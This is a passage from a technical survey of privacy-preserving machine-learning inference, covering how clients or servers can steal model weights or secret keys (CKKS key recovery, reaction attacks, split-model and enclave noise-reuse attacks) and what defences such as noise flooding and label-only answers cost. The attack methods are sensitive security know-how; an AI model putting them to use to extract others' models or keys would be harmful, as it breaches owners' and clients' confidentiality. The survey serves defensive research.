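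An attacker could win the same game with an advantage of 1 against a trusted party that returns only answers, by proposing two models that classify some image differently. An advantage of 1 therefore does not by itself prove that a protocol leaks more than its answers. The stronger evidence against SAFHIRE is that the client recovers weights from inside the network, including weights that have no effect on the label of any particular image.

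The game shows why the differential privacy argument addresses the wrong question. Input privacy requires a model's results on two inputs to look similar, whereas model confidentiality compares the results of two models on the same input. A mechanism can therefore keep inputs private without keeping the model confidential. For example, a service that ignores its input and always returns its first weight is perfectly private for inputs but reveals that weight to everyone.

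Even the input privacy does not hold. Suppose one input produces the value 3 and another produces 4. With noise below one half, the first result always lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and the second between 3.5 and 4.5. These ranges do not overlap, so a single result reveals which of the two inputs was used. Differential privacy permits this only if δ is at least 1, where it guarantees nothing, so shuffling has no privacy to strengthen.

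SAFHIRE's designers had suggested increasing the noise as a further defence. Kim and Lee measured how much noise it would take to stop the client from identifying which of 20 separately trained ResNet-20 models the server was using:

| Noise, as a multiple of the limit for correct decryption | Models identified, out of 20 | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 82.2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1 | 59.0 per cent |
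| 5,000 | 1 | 10.1 per cent |

Noise at 100 times the limit barely changes the accuracy because the network tolerates small errors, but the client still identifies every model. Noise large enough to prevent identification also makes the service much less useful. The client can also repeat its queries and average the results, and at 1,000 times the limit, five repetitions reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.38.

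The harm from the sorted columns depends on what the owner wants to hide. They reliably reveal which model a service runs. Kim and Lee also used them to trace 15 fine-tuned models to the models they came from, without a mistake. The columns are less useful for copying a model's behaviour. Adding information from them to ordinary training on the service's scores made copies up to 3.1 percentage points more accurate, but columns from an unrelated model helped almost as much, so most of the gain did not come from the stolen weights.

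Kim and Lee say that Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 avoid their attack because they keep intermediate values in shares that the client cannot read. But Lehmkuhl and colleagues list all three among the protocols in which a client can shift those values. A design therefore has to prevent the client from both reading and changing intermediate values.

### Keeping only one part of the model secret

A server can also save time by encrypting only a small part of a model and letting the client run the rest. Concrete-ML, the framework behind the digit classifier that Chaturvedi and colleagues copied, offers an example with GPT2-Small, an early language model. The server keeps the weights of one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the text, and the client has the rest of the model. The client computes everything up to that head, sends the server the encrypted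 values, decrypts the head's output and finishes the computation. The designers assumed that the client could not run the model on its own without that head.

Folkerts and Tsoutsos (2024), in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, copied the head by sending it random numbers and training a replacement on the outputs. The replacement's mean squared error was 0.0020 with 1,000 queries and 0.0018 with 50,000, so the additional queries hardly helped.

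So few queries are enough because each one returns many numbers. The head has three matrices of 768 by 64, or 147,456 weights in total. Every query returns 8 × 64 = 512 numbers, so 1,000 queries return 512,000, more than three for each weight. A low output error cannot establish that the exact weights were recovered, although Folkerts and Tsoutsos describe the result that way. Two of the three matrices affect the output only through their product, so different pairs of matrices give the same head, and a client that wants to run the model can use any of these pairs equally well.

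The client in this attack follows the protocol, and the encryption reveals only the output the designers intended. They included an internal component's output in the official answer, which would be consistent with a proof of per-execution security. But they wrongly assumed that withholding one piece of the model would protect all of it. Folkerts and Tsoutsos recommend encrypting several consecutive layers, which makes the secret part harder to learn but slower to run.

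*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model (2026)* acknowledges a similar weakness more openly. In this system for analysing DNA, the client decrypts and re-encrypts values at several points in the computation, so a determined client can recover the weights of each segment by ordinary regression. The paper calls the model's confidentiality "operational rather than cryptographic", meaning that keeping the weights on the server discourages casual copying but does not prevent a deliberate attempt.

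### Noise that comes from a short list

Companies that install a model on a customer's device face a related problem. The device's secure enclave is too slow to run a large model, so it passes the heavy matrix multiplications to the graphics processor, which the customer controls. The company scrambles the weights stored there, and the enclave keeps the secret order needed to use them. To hide this order, the enclave adds random noise *m* to a list of values *a* before it sends them out. The processor multiplies the sum by the matrix *W*, and the enclave subtracts the noise's contribution:

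$$(a + m)W - mW = aW.$$

This is secure if the enclave uses new random noise each time. But computing *mW* for new noise takes as much work as the multiplication the enclave is meant to avoid. Practical systems therefore store a small set of noise lists and their products, and mix them in random proportions for each query.

The mixtures look random, but if the enclave stores ten noise lists, every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace, even if each list contains thousands of numbers. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker who observes enough queries can identify this subspace and separate the noise from the data. The attacker can then recover the secret order and unscramble the weights. This took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model.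 The attack also works on models with 405 billion parameters.

Saini and colleagues assume that the enclave is perfectly secure and that the attacker controls everything else on the device. A remote client of a cloud service does not have this control. The protocol broke a basic rule of encryption with random masks by reusing them.

A second attack exploits the same shortcut in systems that check whether the graphics processor computes correctly. The enclave mixes the real data with test inputs whose answers it already knows. In Soter, one such system, every test is a combination of ten stored inputs. An attacker who identifies the subspace these inputs span can answer the tests correctly and falsify the other results.

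### A server that returns the model itself

In outsourced inference, the server can be dishonest too. A company that lacks computing power may encrypt its model and rent a server to run it. The client encrypts its record under its own key, and the server combines the two ciphertexts without being able to read either. The result is encrypted under both keys. The company removes its layer of encryption, then the client removes the other, so only the client sees the prediction.

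Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) point out in *SONNI* that nothing in this arrangement forces the server to return a prediction. A server that cooperates with the client can return the encrypted model parameters instead. The company removes its layer of encryption as usual, and the client decrypts the parameters. The company does not notice because it cannot read the reply, and letting it do so would expose the client's prediction. The original security analysis covered only servers that compute the right function, even if they try to learn from what they see.

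In Sperling and Kulkarni's solution, one ciphertext holds many numbers, in positions called slots. The company hides test values in a few slots and has the server apply a function of the company's choice to them. The server does not know which slots contain tests. Before the client can read its prediction, it must send a hash of the test results, a short code that the company compares with its own calculation. If the codes differ, the company stops. Until the check succeeds, a random multiplier hides the values from the client.

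If *d* slots carry predictions and *m* carry tests, the chance of stealing *k* parameters without detection is at most about

$$\left(\frac{d}{d+m}\right)^k.$$

If the server hides one parameter in each reply, which gives it the best chance, then with 2 tests among 1,024 slots the chance of stealing all 32,768 parameters of a small model is 1.5 × 10<sup>−28</sup>. The tests take up only 0.2 per cent of the slots.

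This figure is too favourable, because a thief can stop early or may value even part of the model. With two tests, each attempt has a 1 in 512 chance of detection, so the server can pass on 511 parameters on average before the company notices. The server has about an even chance of stealing 1 per cent of this model undetected. With 512 tests, the chance of stealing even ten parameters falls below one in a thousand, but the tests fill half of every ciphertext. The company also cannot tell from this method whether the server or the client cheated.

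### Valid queries pass every check

A client can misuse a service while following every rule of the protocol. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes an attack in which a "malicious client" tries to change a prediction. For example, an intruder might want a face-recognition system to identify them as an administrator. The client starts with an ordinary image and alters one component at a time, from broad patterns to fine detail. After each change, it reads the scores and keeps the change if the correct class has become less likely. The attack succeeded with 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier attacks of the same kind.

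Every image in this attack is a valid input, and the client reads only the official scores. Authenticated shares would therefore not stop the attack, which would work equally well against an unencrypted service. Xue and colleagues propose adding noise to the scores and to the layer before them. In their experiments, this reduced the attack's success rate by about 92 per cent and increased the number of queries more than tenfold.

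The same limit applies to copying a model. Xu and colleagues aim for a protocol from which even a malicious client learns only the inference output. Such a protocol removes the advantage a client gained by shifting its shares, so the client must return to attacks that use only the model's answers. Those attacks can require enormous resources against a deep network that returns only labels, but a linear classifier that returns scores is as easy to copy as it was without the checks.

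## Does the encryption weaken as queries accumulate?

Some encrypted services are secure for a few hundred queries but not for a million, even if everyone follows the protocol. This can happen with CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song), a homomorphic encryption scheme. HE-OFT uses a version of CKKS, which is popular for machine learning because it computes quickly on real numbers by allowing small errors in the results. These errors depend on the secret key, so the results can reveal the key.

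### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

In a simplified version of the scheme, the secret key is a list of numbers *s*. To encrypt a message *m*, one draws a random list *a* and a small random error *e*, and computes

$$b = \langle s, a\rangle + m + e \pmod q,$$

where ⟨*s*, *a*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). Whoever holds the key subtracts ⟨*s*, *a*⟩ from *b* and gets *m* + *e*. An exact scheme spaces its messages far enough apart that rounding then removes *e*. CKKS skips the rounding and returns *m* + *e*, since most machine-learning programs can tolerate a small error.

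Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, pointed out that anyone who has both the ciphertext and this result can subtract one from the other and get ⟨*s*, *a*⟩ without any error. Suppose the key is (3, 5), and two ciphertexts both contain the message 20:

| *a* | *b* | CKKS result | *b* minus CKKS result | *b* minus exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
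| (10, 4) | 71 | 21 | 50 | 51 |
| (2, 7) | 60 | 19 | 41 | 40 |

The CKKS results give the equations 10*s*<sub>1</sub> + 4*s*<sub>2</sub> = 50 and 2*s*<sub>1</sub> + 7*s*<sub>2</sub> = 41, whose solution is the key. The exact results give 51 and 40 on the right-hand sides instead, each off by an unknown error. The encryption relies on the difficulty of solving equations with such errors when there are thousands of unknowns. Real CKKS uses polynomials instead of lists, and a single ciphertext and its result usually provide enough equations to find the whole key.

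Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source libraries, using computations of variance and approximations of the logistic and exponential functions. With most settings, the attack recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took at most about a minute, although the parameters should have provided well over 256 bits of security. The libraries' developers responded by warning users or adding countermeasures.

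The attacker needs both the ciphertext and the decrypted result. In a simple prediction service, the client already has the key, so the attack is useful only to the server. If the hospital shared its decrypted scores with the company, perhaps to report a fault, the company could compute the hospital's key and read every record encrypted under it. The risk is greater when several parties hold the key jointly, as in HE-OFT, because clients then receive results under a key that also protects the model and that none of them should know.

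### A definition that includes decrypted results

CKKS meets the usual definition of secure encryption, *IND-CPA* (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). In this definition, the attacker proposes two messages, receives an encryption of one and guesses which it was, without ever seeing a decrypted result.

Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger definition, *IND-CPA-D*. The attacker may propose many pairs of messages and choose computations to run on the ciphertexts. It may also see the decrypted result of a computation, but only if exact computation would give the same answer for both candidate messages. Without this condition, the answer would show which message was encrypted. The attacker may not submit forged ciphertexts.

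If an exact scheme is secure against an attacker that sees no decrypted results, it stays secure when the attacker sees them, because the attacker could already calculate every permitted result. An approximate scheme can weaken as decrypted results accumulate. For any fixed *q* of at least 2, Li and Micciancio constructed a scheme that is secure for *q* decryptions but not for *q* + 1. It splits the key into *q* + 1 shares, which reveal the key only when all of them are combined, and hides one share in the error of each result. Another of their schemes is secure against an attacker that fixes its queries in advance, but not against one that chooses its second query after seeing the first result, which can recover the key. Both schemes are artificial, but they show that the number of queries and how they are chosen can affect the encryption itself.

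The equivalence for exact schemes depends on decryption almost never failing. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), cryptographers until recently believed that the exact schemes BFV, BGV and CGGI were safe, but researchers have since recovered keys from several mainstream libraries. *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, a thread on the forum of the widely used library OpenFHE, explains one cause. The library set its parameters on the assumption that programs add independent ciphertexts. But adding a ciphertext to itself doubles the noise, so doubling the result *n* times in this way makes the noise 2<sup>n</sup> times as large, which can be too much for the rounding to remove. The wrong results then give an attacker information about the noise. Larger parameters prevent this.

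### Hiding the error in more noise

The standard defence for CKKS is *noise flooding*, adding fresh random noise to each decrypted result before anyone else sees it. The noisy result follows a bell curve centred on the approximate result. If the curve is wide enough, a single sample reveals little about whether its centre is the approximate result or the exact one. Many samples together reveal more, so the required width grows with the number of decryptions *q*.

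In August 2026, Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, published a computer-checked proof of this dependence. An attacker who makes at most *q* adaptive decryption queries wins the IND-CPA-D game with probability

$$\Pr[\text{win}] \;\le\; \beta + \frac{\sqrt{qn}}{2\gamma}.$$

Here β bounds the attacker's chance of winning without any decrypted results. The number *n* is the dimension of the plaintext, meaning the number of integer coordinates that receive noise. The multiplier γ sets the width of the noise, so a ciphertext with an error of at most *e* receives noise with a standard deviation of γ*e*.

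The proof measures the difference between the real results and error-free ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one decryption, the error shifts each of the *n* coordinates by at most *e*, which contributes at most 1/(2γ<sup>2</sup>) per coordinate, or *n*/(2γ<sup>2</sup>) in total. Over *q* decryptions, even adaptive ones, the total is at most *qn*/(2γ<sup>2</sup>). By Pinsker's inequality, the attacker's chance of winning changes by at most the square root of half this total, which is √(*qn*)/(2γ). Applying the inequality to each decryption separately and adding the results would give the much weaker bound *q*√*n*/(2γ).

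For example, take *n* = 2<sup>15</sup> and a maximum extra advantage of 2<sup>−40</sup>, about one in a trillion. The two bounds require these values of γ:

| Decryptions *q* | γ from the square-root bound | γ from the linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2<sup>46.5</sup> | 2<sup>46.5</sup> |
| 2<sup>10</sup> (about a thousand) | 2<sup>51.5</sup> | 2<sup>56.5</sup> |
| 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) | 2<sup>56.5</sup> | 2<sup>66.5</sup> |
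| 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) | 2<sup>66.5</sup> | 2<sup>86.5</sup> |

Under the square-root bound, doubling *q* requires multiplying γ by √2, which adds half a bit of noise. No fixed γ covers unlimited queries, but a trillion decryptions require only 20 more bits of noise than one does. An operator can therefore plan for more queries than any client could make. The proof covers a general scheme whose error bound always holds. Lee and colleagues have not verified any particular CKKS implementation or set of parameters.

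Most of the noise is needed even for a single decryption. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (2022), Li, Micciancio and colleagues gave the first proof that flooding works and estimated that it takes about 75 bits of noise at the usual 128-bit security level. About 45 bits suffice if the operator accepts a 64-bit level for the part of the guarantee that the noise provides. They also described an attack that wins the IND-CPA-D game if the noise is substantially smaller, so there is little room to reduce it.

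The error bound *e* must also hold in the worst case. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues attacked OpenFHE when its noise was based on the average error, and recovered the key from a single shared result. A preprint announced by the IACR (2024), the cryptographers' professional association, tested whether smaller amounts of noise could at least resist known attacks. Guessing attacks were feasible for every parameter set, whether the variance of the added noise equaled that of the existing noise or was 100 times as large.

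According to OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, the default setting supports at least 128 decryptions of the same or related ciphertexts, and at least 10,000 in practice. Users can raise the number, but they lose half a bit of precision each time they double it. These settings have no proof of IND-CPA-D security, so OpenFHE offers a separate flooding mode for that.

### Half a million copies of the same query

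As mentioned earlier, a client of HE-OFT can average away the noise in the replies to a repeated query and then, with the server's help, compute the secret key. Each reply decrypts to

$$c_0 + c_1 s + E,$$

where (*c*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>) is the server's ciphertext, *s* is the collective key and *E* is the added noise, the only part that changes between identical queries. Averaging *k* replies reduces the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/√*k*. Once the average is within half a unit of the true value in every coefficient, rounding gives *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*s* exactly. Rounding removed SAFHIRE's noise in the same way, but without any averaging because that noise was already small enough.

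The server knows *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub>, but the client does not. Together, the client and server can subtract *c*<sub>0</sub> and solve for the key *s*. This key decrypts the shared head and everything the other organisations have uploaded under the same key, including their queries.

Kanpak and colleagues estimate that the attack takes *k* ≈ 81σ<sup>2</sup> repetitions. For all 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768) coefficients to round correctly, half a unit should be about 4.5 standard deviations of the average, so 4.5σ/√*k* = 1/2. With ten organisations at the noise level tested, *k* is about 500,000 (σ is about 80). At 56 seconds per query, the fastest projected time on a graphics processor, the attack would take about 11 months. Neither the client nor the server has to break a rule, because HE-OFT allows a client to repeat a query.

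A client can evade a check for duplicate queries by encrypting the same features again, but the server then produces a different ciphertext with a different error, so averaging no longer isolates a single value. The added noise must still be large enough for the total number of decryptions, which requires another half a bit of noise each time that total doubles. Once the organisations have performed that many decryptions, they need a new key.

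Kanpak and colleagues recommend raising the standard deviation of the noise to 2<sup>25</sup>. By the same formula, the attack would then take about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> repetitions. HE-OFT can tolerate this much noise because it returns only a label, which needs a few bits of precision. The system scales its results by 2<sup>45</sup>, so noise of this size leaves about 20 bits. In 150 test conversions, the client always received the correct label. A service that returns precise scores could tolerate less noise.

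But even this noise does not satisfy the security proof, which requires noise 2<sup>λ/2</sup> times as large as the error in the ciphertext, or 2<sup>64</sup> times at the usual security level of λ = 128. Noise that large would exceed the scale of 2<sup>45</sup> and erase the label. The recommended noise is only 8 to 12 bits larger than the error. If the bound of Lee and colleagues also applied to shared keys, a 12-bit margin would guarantee no security after about 2,000 decryptions. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. Satisfying the proof would require a larger scale and larger ciphertexts, so every operation would require more computation. Nobody knows whether an attacker could exploit the gap between the recommended noise and the noise the proof requires.

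### A server that watches the client's reaction

Noise flooding relies on the server returning honestly computed ciphertexts. A dishonest server can learn the key without seeing a decrypted result if it can observe whether the client accepts its replies. For example, a client might check that the decrypted scores are in a plausible range and resend the query if they are not.

Suppose the server guesses that the key *s* is *u*. It can change a ciphertext (*a*, *b*) to (*a* + *t*, *b* + *ut*), where *t* is large. This changes the decrypted result by *t*(*u* − *s*). If the guess is right, the change is zero and the client accepts the reply. Otherwise the result is almost certainly out of range. Guessing the whole key like this would be hopeless, because a key of *N* coefficients that can each be −1, 0 or 1 has 3<sup>N</sup> possible values.

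Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, found a way to test one coefficient of the secret key at a time. The server uses the client's public encryption key and its public rotation keys, which allow a server to rearrange encrypted values. It finds out which coefficients are not zero with *N* queries, then finds the sign of each nonzero coefficient with one more query, for a total of at most 2*N*. The secret key contains about 1.58*N* bits of information and each reaction reveals at most one bit, so no attack of this kind could use many fewer queries.

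In the experiments Bian and colleagues published in October 2026, the attack always recovered the key. For *N* = 65,536, it took about 109,000 queries and a little over two hours. Some implementations use keys with few non-zero coefficients, which makes the attack much easier. With 128 non-zero coefficients out of 65,536, the attack took about 1,800 queries and some further computation.

In this attack, the server's queries are the replies it sends to the client, so it can collect enough of the client's reactions only if the client keeps using the same key. Checking for duplicate ciphertexts does not help, because the server randomises every ciphertext. IND-CPA-D does not cover the attack, because the server forges its ciphertexts. The attack fails if the client's visible behaviour does not depend on the decrypted result, or if the client can verify the server's computation before decrypting.

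### Traces of the model in the reply

Noise can also reveal the model to a client that holds the key. Suppose a server has the secret weights (2, −1) and uses an exact scheme that multiplies messages by 100 to keep them apart from the noise. The client encrypts the input (4, 3) with the noise values 3 and −2. The server computes the weighted sum under encryption, and its reply decrypts to

$$100\,(2\cdot 4 - 1\cdot 3) + (2\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 2) = 508.$$

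Normally the client would round this to 500 and read the answer as 5. But the client chose the noise in its own ciphertexts, so the remaining 8 gives it a second equation. It solves 4*w*<sub>1</sub> + 3*w*<sub>2</sub> = 5 and 3*w*<sub>1</sub> − 2*w*<sub>2</sub> = 8, and gets both weights from one query. A trusted party would have given it only the first equation. In a real scheme, other operations add more noise, but the total noise still depends on the weights.

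*Function privacy*, also called circuit privacy, means that the reply reveals nothing about the server's computation beyond its result. Ordinary homomorphic encryption does not guarantee this. Kluczniak and Santato note in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that the returned ciphertexts may completely leak the function the server computed.

For exact schemes, the server can flood the reply with noise, randomise the computation as it proceeds, or repeatedly bootstrap the ciphertext, which reduces its noise. Or the client and server can decrypt the reply inside a multiparty protocol that gives the client only the rounded answer. This last method does not automatically work for CKKS, because the approximate answer itself contains the error.

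Kluczniak and Santato proved that flooding can make CKKS function-private, but the noise has to grow exponentially with the security parameter. If it grows more slowly, an efficient attack exists. They also showed that encrypting the model under a second key doesn't let the server use much less noise, contrary to a common belief. The amount needed is practically the same because the protection comes from the noise added during decryption.

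A reply can also contain unintended values. According to OpenFHE's security notes, the library's summation function may leave extra information in ciphertext slots other than the one holding the result. The server can remove it by multiplying those slots by zero, as HE-OFT does before it returns a label.

### What larger parameters can and cannot repair

Protocols that use only secret sharing and garbled circuits have no ciphertext noise, so none of these attacks applies to them. Exact homomorphic schemes resist key recovery from honestly computed results if their parameters make decryption errors negligible, but their replies still need protection to hide the function the server computed. Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS does not affect a client that keeps its decrypted results private.

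For services that do share CKKS results, more noise and larger ciphertexts can make key recovery require an impractical number of queries, but they slow the service. The same approach can remove traces of the model from the reply. Stopping the reaction attack instead requires changing how the client behaves or what it verifies.

None of these repairs limits what the answers themselves reveal. In their proof, Lee and colleagues compare noise around the approximate result with noise around the exact result, so even in the ideal case the attacker gets a noisy version of the exact answer. In HE-OFT, the larger noise protects the key but doesn't change any label, so an attacker needs no more queries than before to copy the head.

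## Can a server that cannot read its queries still resist extraction?

A company that hosts an ordinary diagnostic classifier can read what its clients send. If an account's records keep approaching a point where the diagnosis changes, the company can guess that somebody is tracing the model's boundaries and close the account. In an encrypted service, the company receives only ciphertexts and cannot efficiently determine whether one holds a real patient's record or an invented one. The encryption that protects an honest hospital therefore also hides an attacker's pattern of queries.

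### What the usual defences require

Kanpak and colleagues considered four kinds of published defence against copying and concluded that none of them works for a server like HE-OFT's, which cannot decrypt the queries.

Some services monitor the distribution of each client's queries. PRADA, a system from 2019, tests whether a client's queries look like a systematic sweep of the input space. The server has to read the queries to compare them.

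A server using *adaptive misinformation* deliberately gives wrong answers to inputs that look unlike the model's normal data. A client that invents its inputs then trains its copy on errors, while honest clients mostly get correct answers. The server has to read each input to judge how unusual it is. A client with plenty of realistic data can avoid this defence even on an unencrypted service.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making clients solve a computational puzzle before they get each answer. The puzzle is harder if the query reveals more about the model, so the server has to read the query to set the difficulty. A server that cannot read queries could give all clients equally hard puzzles, but an honest client would then have to do as much computation per query as an attacker.

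Watermarking can help an owner prove that a model was copied, though it does not prevent copying. The server returns wrong labels for a small, secret selection of inputs, and if a rival's model later makes the same mistakes, the owner has evidence of copying. The selection has to be a fixed function of the input and a secret key, because otherwise a client could repeat a query and take the most common label. HE-OFT's server cannot easily apply such a function, because the same input produces a different ciphertext each time the client encrypts it.

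Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring and output controls among the current defences against extraction of large language models. They warn that, as attacks become more efficient, a client may finish copying a model before a monitor reacts.

### Why nobody can act on a ciphertext's content

Kanpak and colleagues proved a result about such decisions (Proposition 1) while studying a different threat. In HE-OFT, the organisations jointly decrypt whatever the server presents to them, so a dishonest server could present the encrypted head instead of a label. With four classes, the whole head fits in one ciphertext, and a single improper request could leak it unless the organisations recognised the request and refused.

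Suppose an organisation applies some efficient test *D* to what it sees, and helps to decrypt only if *D* = 1. Suppose also that everything it sees apart from the ciphertext is independent of the hidden content. Then for any two messages *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub>,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(E(m_0)) = 1] - \Pr[D(E(m_1)) = 1]\bigr| \;\le\; \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

If *D* accepted one message noticeably more often than the other, anyone could use *D* to tell their encryptions apart, and the encryption would not be secure. So an organisation that helps with legitimate labels will help with the stolen head almost as often.

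Kanpak and colleagues extend the argument by analogy to the four defences: blocking the client, misleading it, charging it more and watermarking its answer. Suppose a ciphertext holds either a real patient's record or one an attacker invented. If the server's decision to use a defence depended on which record the ciphertext held, the server could use that decision to break the encryption.

The condition about everything else the decision-maker sees matters because a server may still act on who sent a query, when, and how many came before it. A checker can also verify where a ciphertext came from. HE-OFT's serving computation is deterministic, so a checker with the same encrypted inputs could repeat it and compare the results bit by bit. This would expose a server that presented the head, though the checker would have to recompute every query. The check would not expose a client that copies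 the model with valid queries.

### Detecting copying from the outside

A 2026 case gives some idea of how much a company can detect without reading queries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude language models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are the company's own allegations, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, but objects to fraudulent accounts and to access from regions where it does not offer Claude.

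The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy honest user could easily make that many, so volume alone would not have identified most of the accounts. A company has to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details or similar times of activity. It can do this without reading any prompts.

Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. An encrypted service could also notice such a shift, since it knows which model it runs for each client. But Anthropic also reported that the extraction campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning in autonomous tasks, and a service that couldn't read the prompts would find it hard to establish that.

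Only some of Anthropic's countermeasures would work without access to prompts. Laboratories could still verify accounts more strictly and share the identities of suspicious customers. Classifiers that recognise copying from the wording of requests would not work on ciphertexts. Anthropic also uses behavioural fingerprints, which could combine content with timing and account data.

With HE-OFT, the server can still use signals from outside the encrypted queries, because it learns which organisation sent each one. The organisations that help decrypt the answers learn this too. Kanpak and colleagues count this as a leak, because competitors may not want one another to know how often they use the service. An anonymous channel could hide the sender's identity, but it would also remove the remaining evidence of copying.

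### Attackers whose queries look honest

Reading every query would not guarantee detection either. In 2023, cryptographers studied defences that observe the queries and try to distinguish attackers from honest clients. They proved that, for models that decision trees of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest clients use the model freely and catch attackers before they can reverse engineer it. The proof relies on a common cryptographic assumption.

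The assumption is that *learning parity with noise*, the noisy parity problem from the work of Golowich and colleagues, is hard even for algorithms that run for a very long (subexponential) time. Each answer gives the parity (odd or even) of the number of ones in a secret subset of the input bits, but some answers are wrong. The task is to find the subset.

The attack in the proof uses a technique called *covert learning*. The attacker prepares queries that no efficient observer can tell apart from an honest client's. It can learn the model from the answers because it has secret information about how it made the queries. It prepares them all in advance, so a monitor that looks for queries adapted to earlier answers would find none.

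The theorem does not cover neural networks that classify photographs or text, where honest queries may be harder to imitate. It also does not rule out defences that limit the number of queries, check identities or change the answers for everyone. Monitoring can still catch the many real attackers who will not take so much trouble to disguise themselves. The same research also shows that a monitor that could force every client to query like an honest one would protect any model that is hard to learn from honest queries alone, but under the parity assumption, no such monitor exists for decision trees.

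An encrypted service therefore loses a useful defence, though that defence could not have guaranteed secrecy. The defences that remain easy to use treat every query the same way.

### The price of returning only labels

A server can return a label instead of scores without reading the query. For HE-OFT's linear heads, a client then needs 16 to 260 times as many answers to make a good copy. This defense requires extra computation because the server must find the highest score under encryption, an operation called *argmax*.

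HE-OFT's server runs a knockout tournament, comparing the classes in pairs, then the winners, and so on. This takes two rounds for four classes and seven for a hundred. Each comparison uses a polynomial that approximates the sign of the difference between two scores, and the server must repeatedly bootstrap the ciphertext before it can continue. One bootstrap takes about 23 seconds on a processor core.

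| Classes | Bootstraps per query | Time on one core | Projected time with a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 443 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 14 | 39 | 919 seconds | 118 seconds |
| 100 | 69 | 1,713 seconds | 255 seconds |

With four classes, returning only a label takes about 170 times as much computation as returning a set of scores, while copying the model from labels takes about 16 times as many answers as copying it from scores. The trade-off looks better for the 77-class task, where copying from labels takes 260 times as many answers. CryptPEFT, a two-party system that also evaluates only a small part of a model under encryption, returns scores in 2.26 seconds.

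Other methods compute an argmax faster. If the organisations help to refresh the ciphertexts, the four-class argmax takes 31 seconds instead of 401. But every organisation must then take part in every refresh, and a single 100-class query requires about 1.6 GiB of communication instead of 13.5 MiB. NEXUS, a system with a single key holder, finds the highest of 30,522 scores in 54 seconds per input when it processes 32 inputs together on 32 threads. Protocols that use garbled circuits should also find labels much more efficiently, since those circuits are well suited to comparisons.

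### Random errors in the answers

A server can also return some wrong labels at random without reading the query. Suppose there are two classes and every answer is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others. A client can send the same input *r* times and take the more common answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random results, this vote is wrong with probability at most

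$$e^{-r(1-2\rho)^2/2}.$$

The error shrinks exponentially, so a client needs only a moderate number of repetitions to be almost certain of the right label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned this into a general theorem. If an algorithm can copy a model from *q* correct labels and fails with probability at most δ, then a client can copy it from noisy labels with at most

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

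queries, and fails with probability at most 2δ. Apart from the logarithm, the cost rises by a factor of 12.5 if one answer in ten is wrong, and by a factor of 200 if four in ten are wrong. A service that was wrong half the time would be safe from this attack, but its answers would be worthless.

The number of queries needed in practice can be much lower than the theorem's limit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear classifier with 64 inputs almost exactly using 900 correct labels. With four answers in ten wrong, they needed 36,546, or about 41 times as many. Their algorithm tolerates noise and so avoids the logarithmic factor. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the noise raised the cost of the copy from 9 cents to $3.65.

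Kanpak and colleagues tested what such noise does to honest clients. They used *randomised response*, which in its usual form keeps the model's label with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + C - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other *C* − 1 labels at random. A smaller ε means more noise. The attacker collected 100,000 labels and trained a copy as before.

At ε = 8, the noise made almost no difference to either side. On the four-class news task, the copy kept more than four-fifths of its fidelity until ε fell to 1. At that point, only 37 per cent of the served labels were correct, while always guessing the most common class would have been correct 49 per cent of the time. The copy still agreed with the original head on 77 per cent of inputs, so it was probably a better classifier than the service it came from.

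The formula helps explain this result. At ε = 1 with four classes, the server keeps the model's label about 48 per cent of the time and returns each of the others about 17 per cent of the time. The model's label is still the most common answer, so a copy trained on many answers can recover it. An honest client that sends one query has to accept whichever label it gets.

The other tasks gave no better result. On the encyclopedia task, accuracy fell by a larger fraction than the copy's fidelity at every setting below ε = 8. On the 77-class banking task, the noise eventually hurt the copy more than the service, but by then only 2.8 per cent of the served labels were right. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 8.3 per cent of the time. Kanpak and colleagues therefore chose to limit queries instead of adding noise. (Noise that protects individual training records has a different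 aim, and these results do not count against it.)

### Errors concentrated near the boundary

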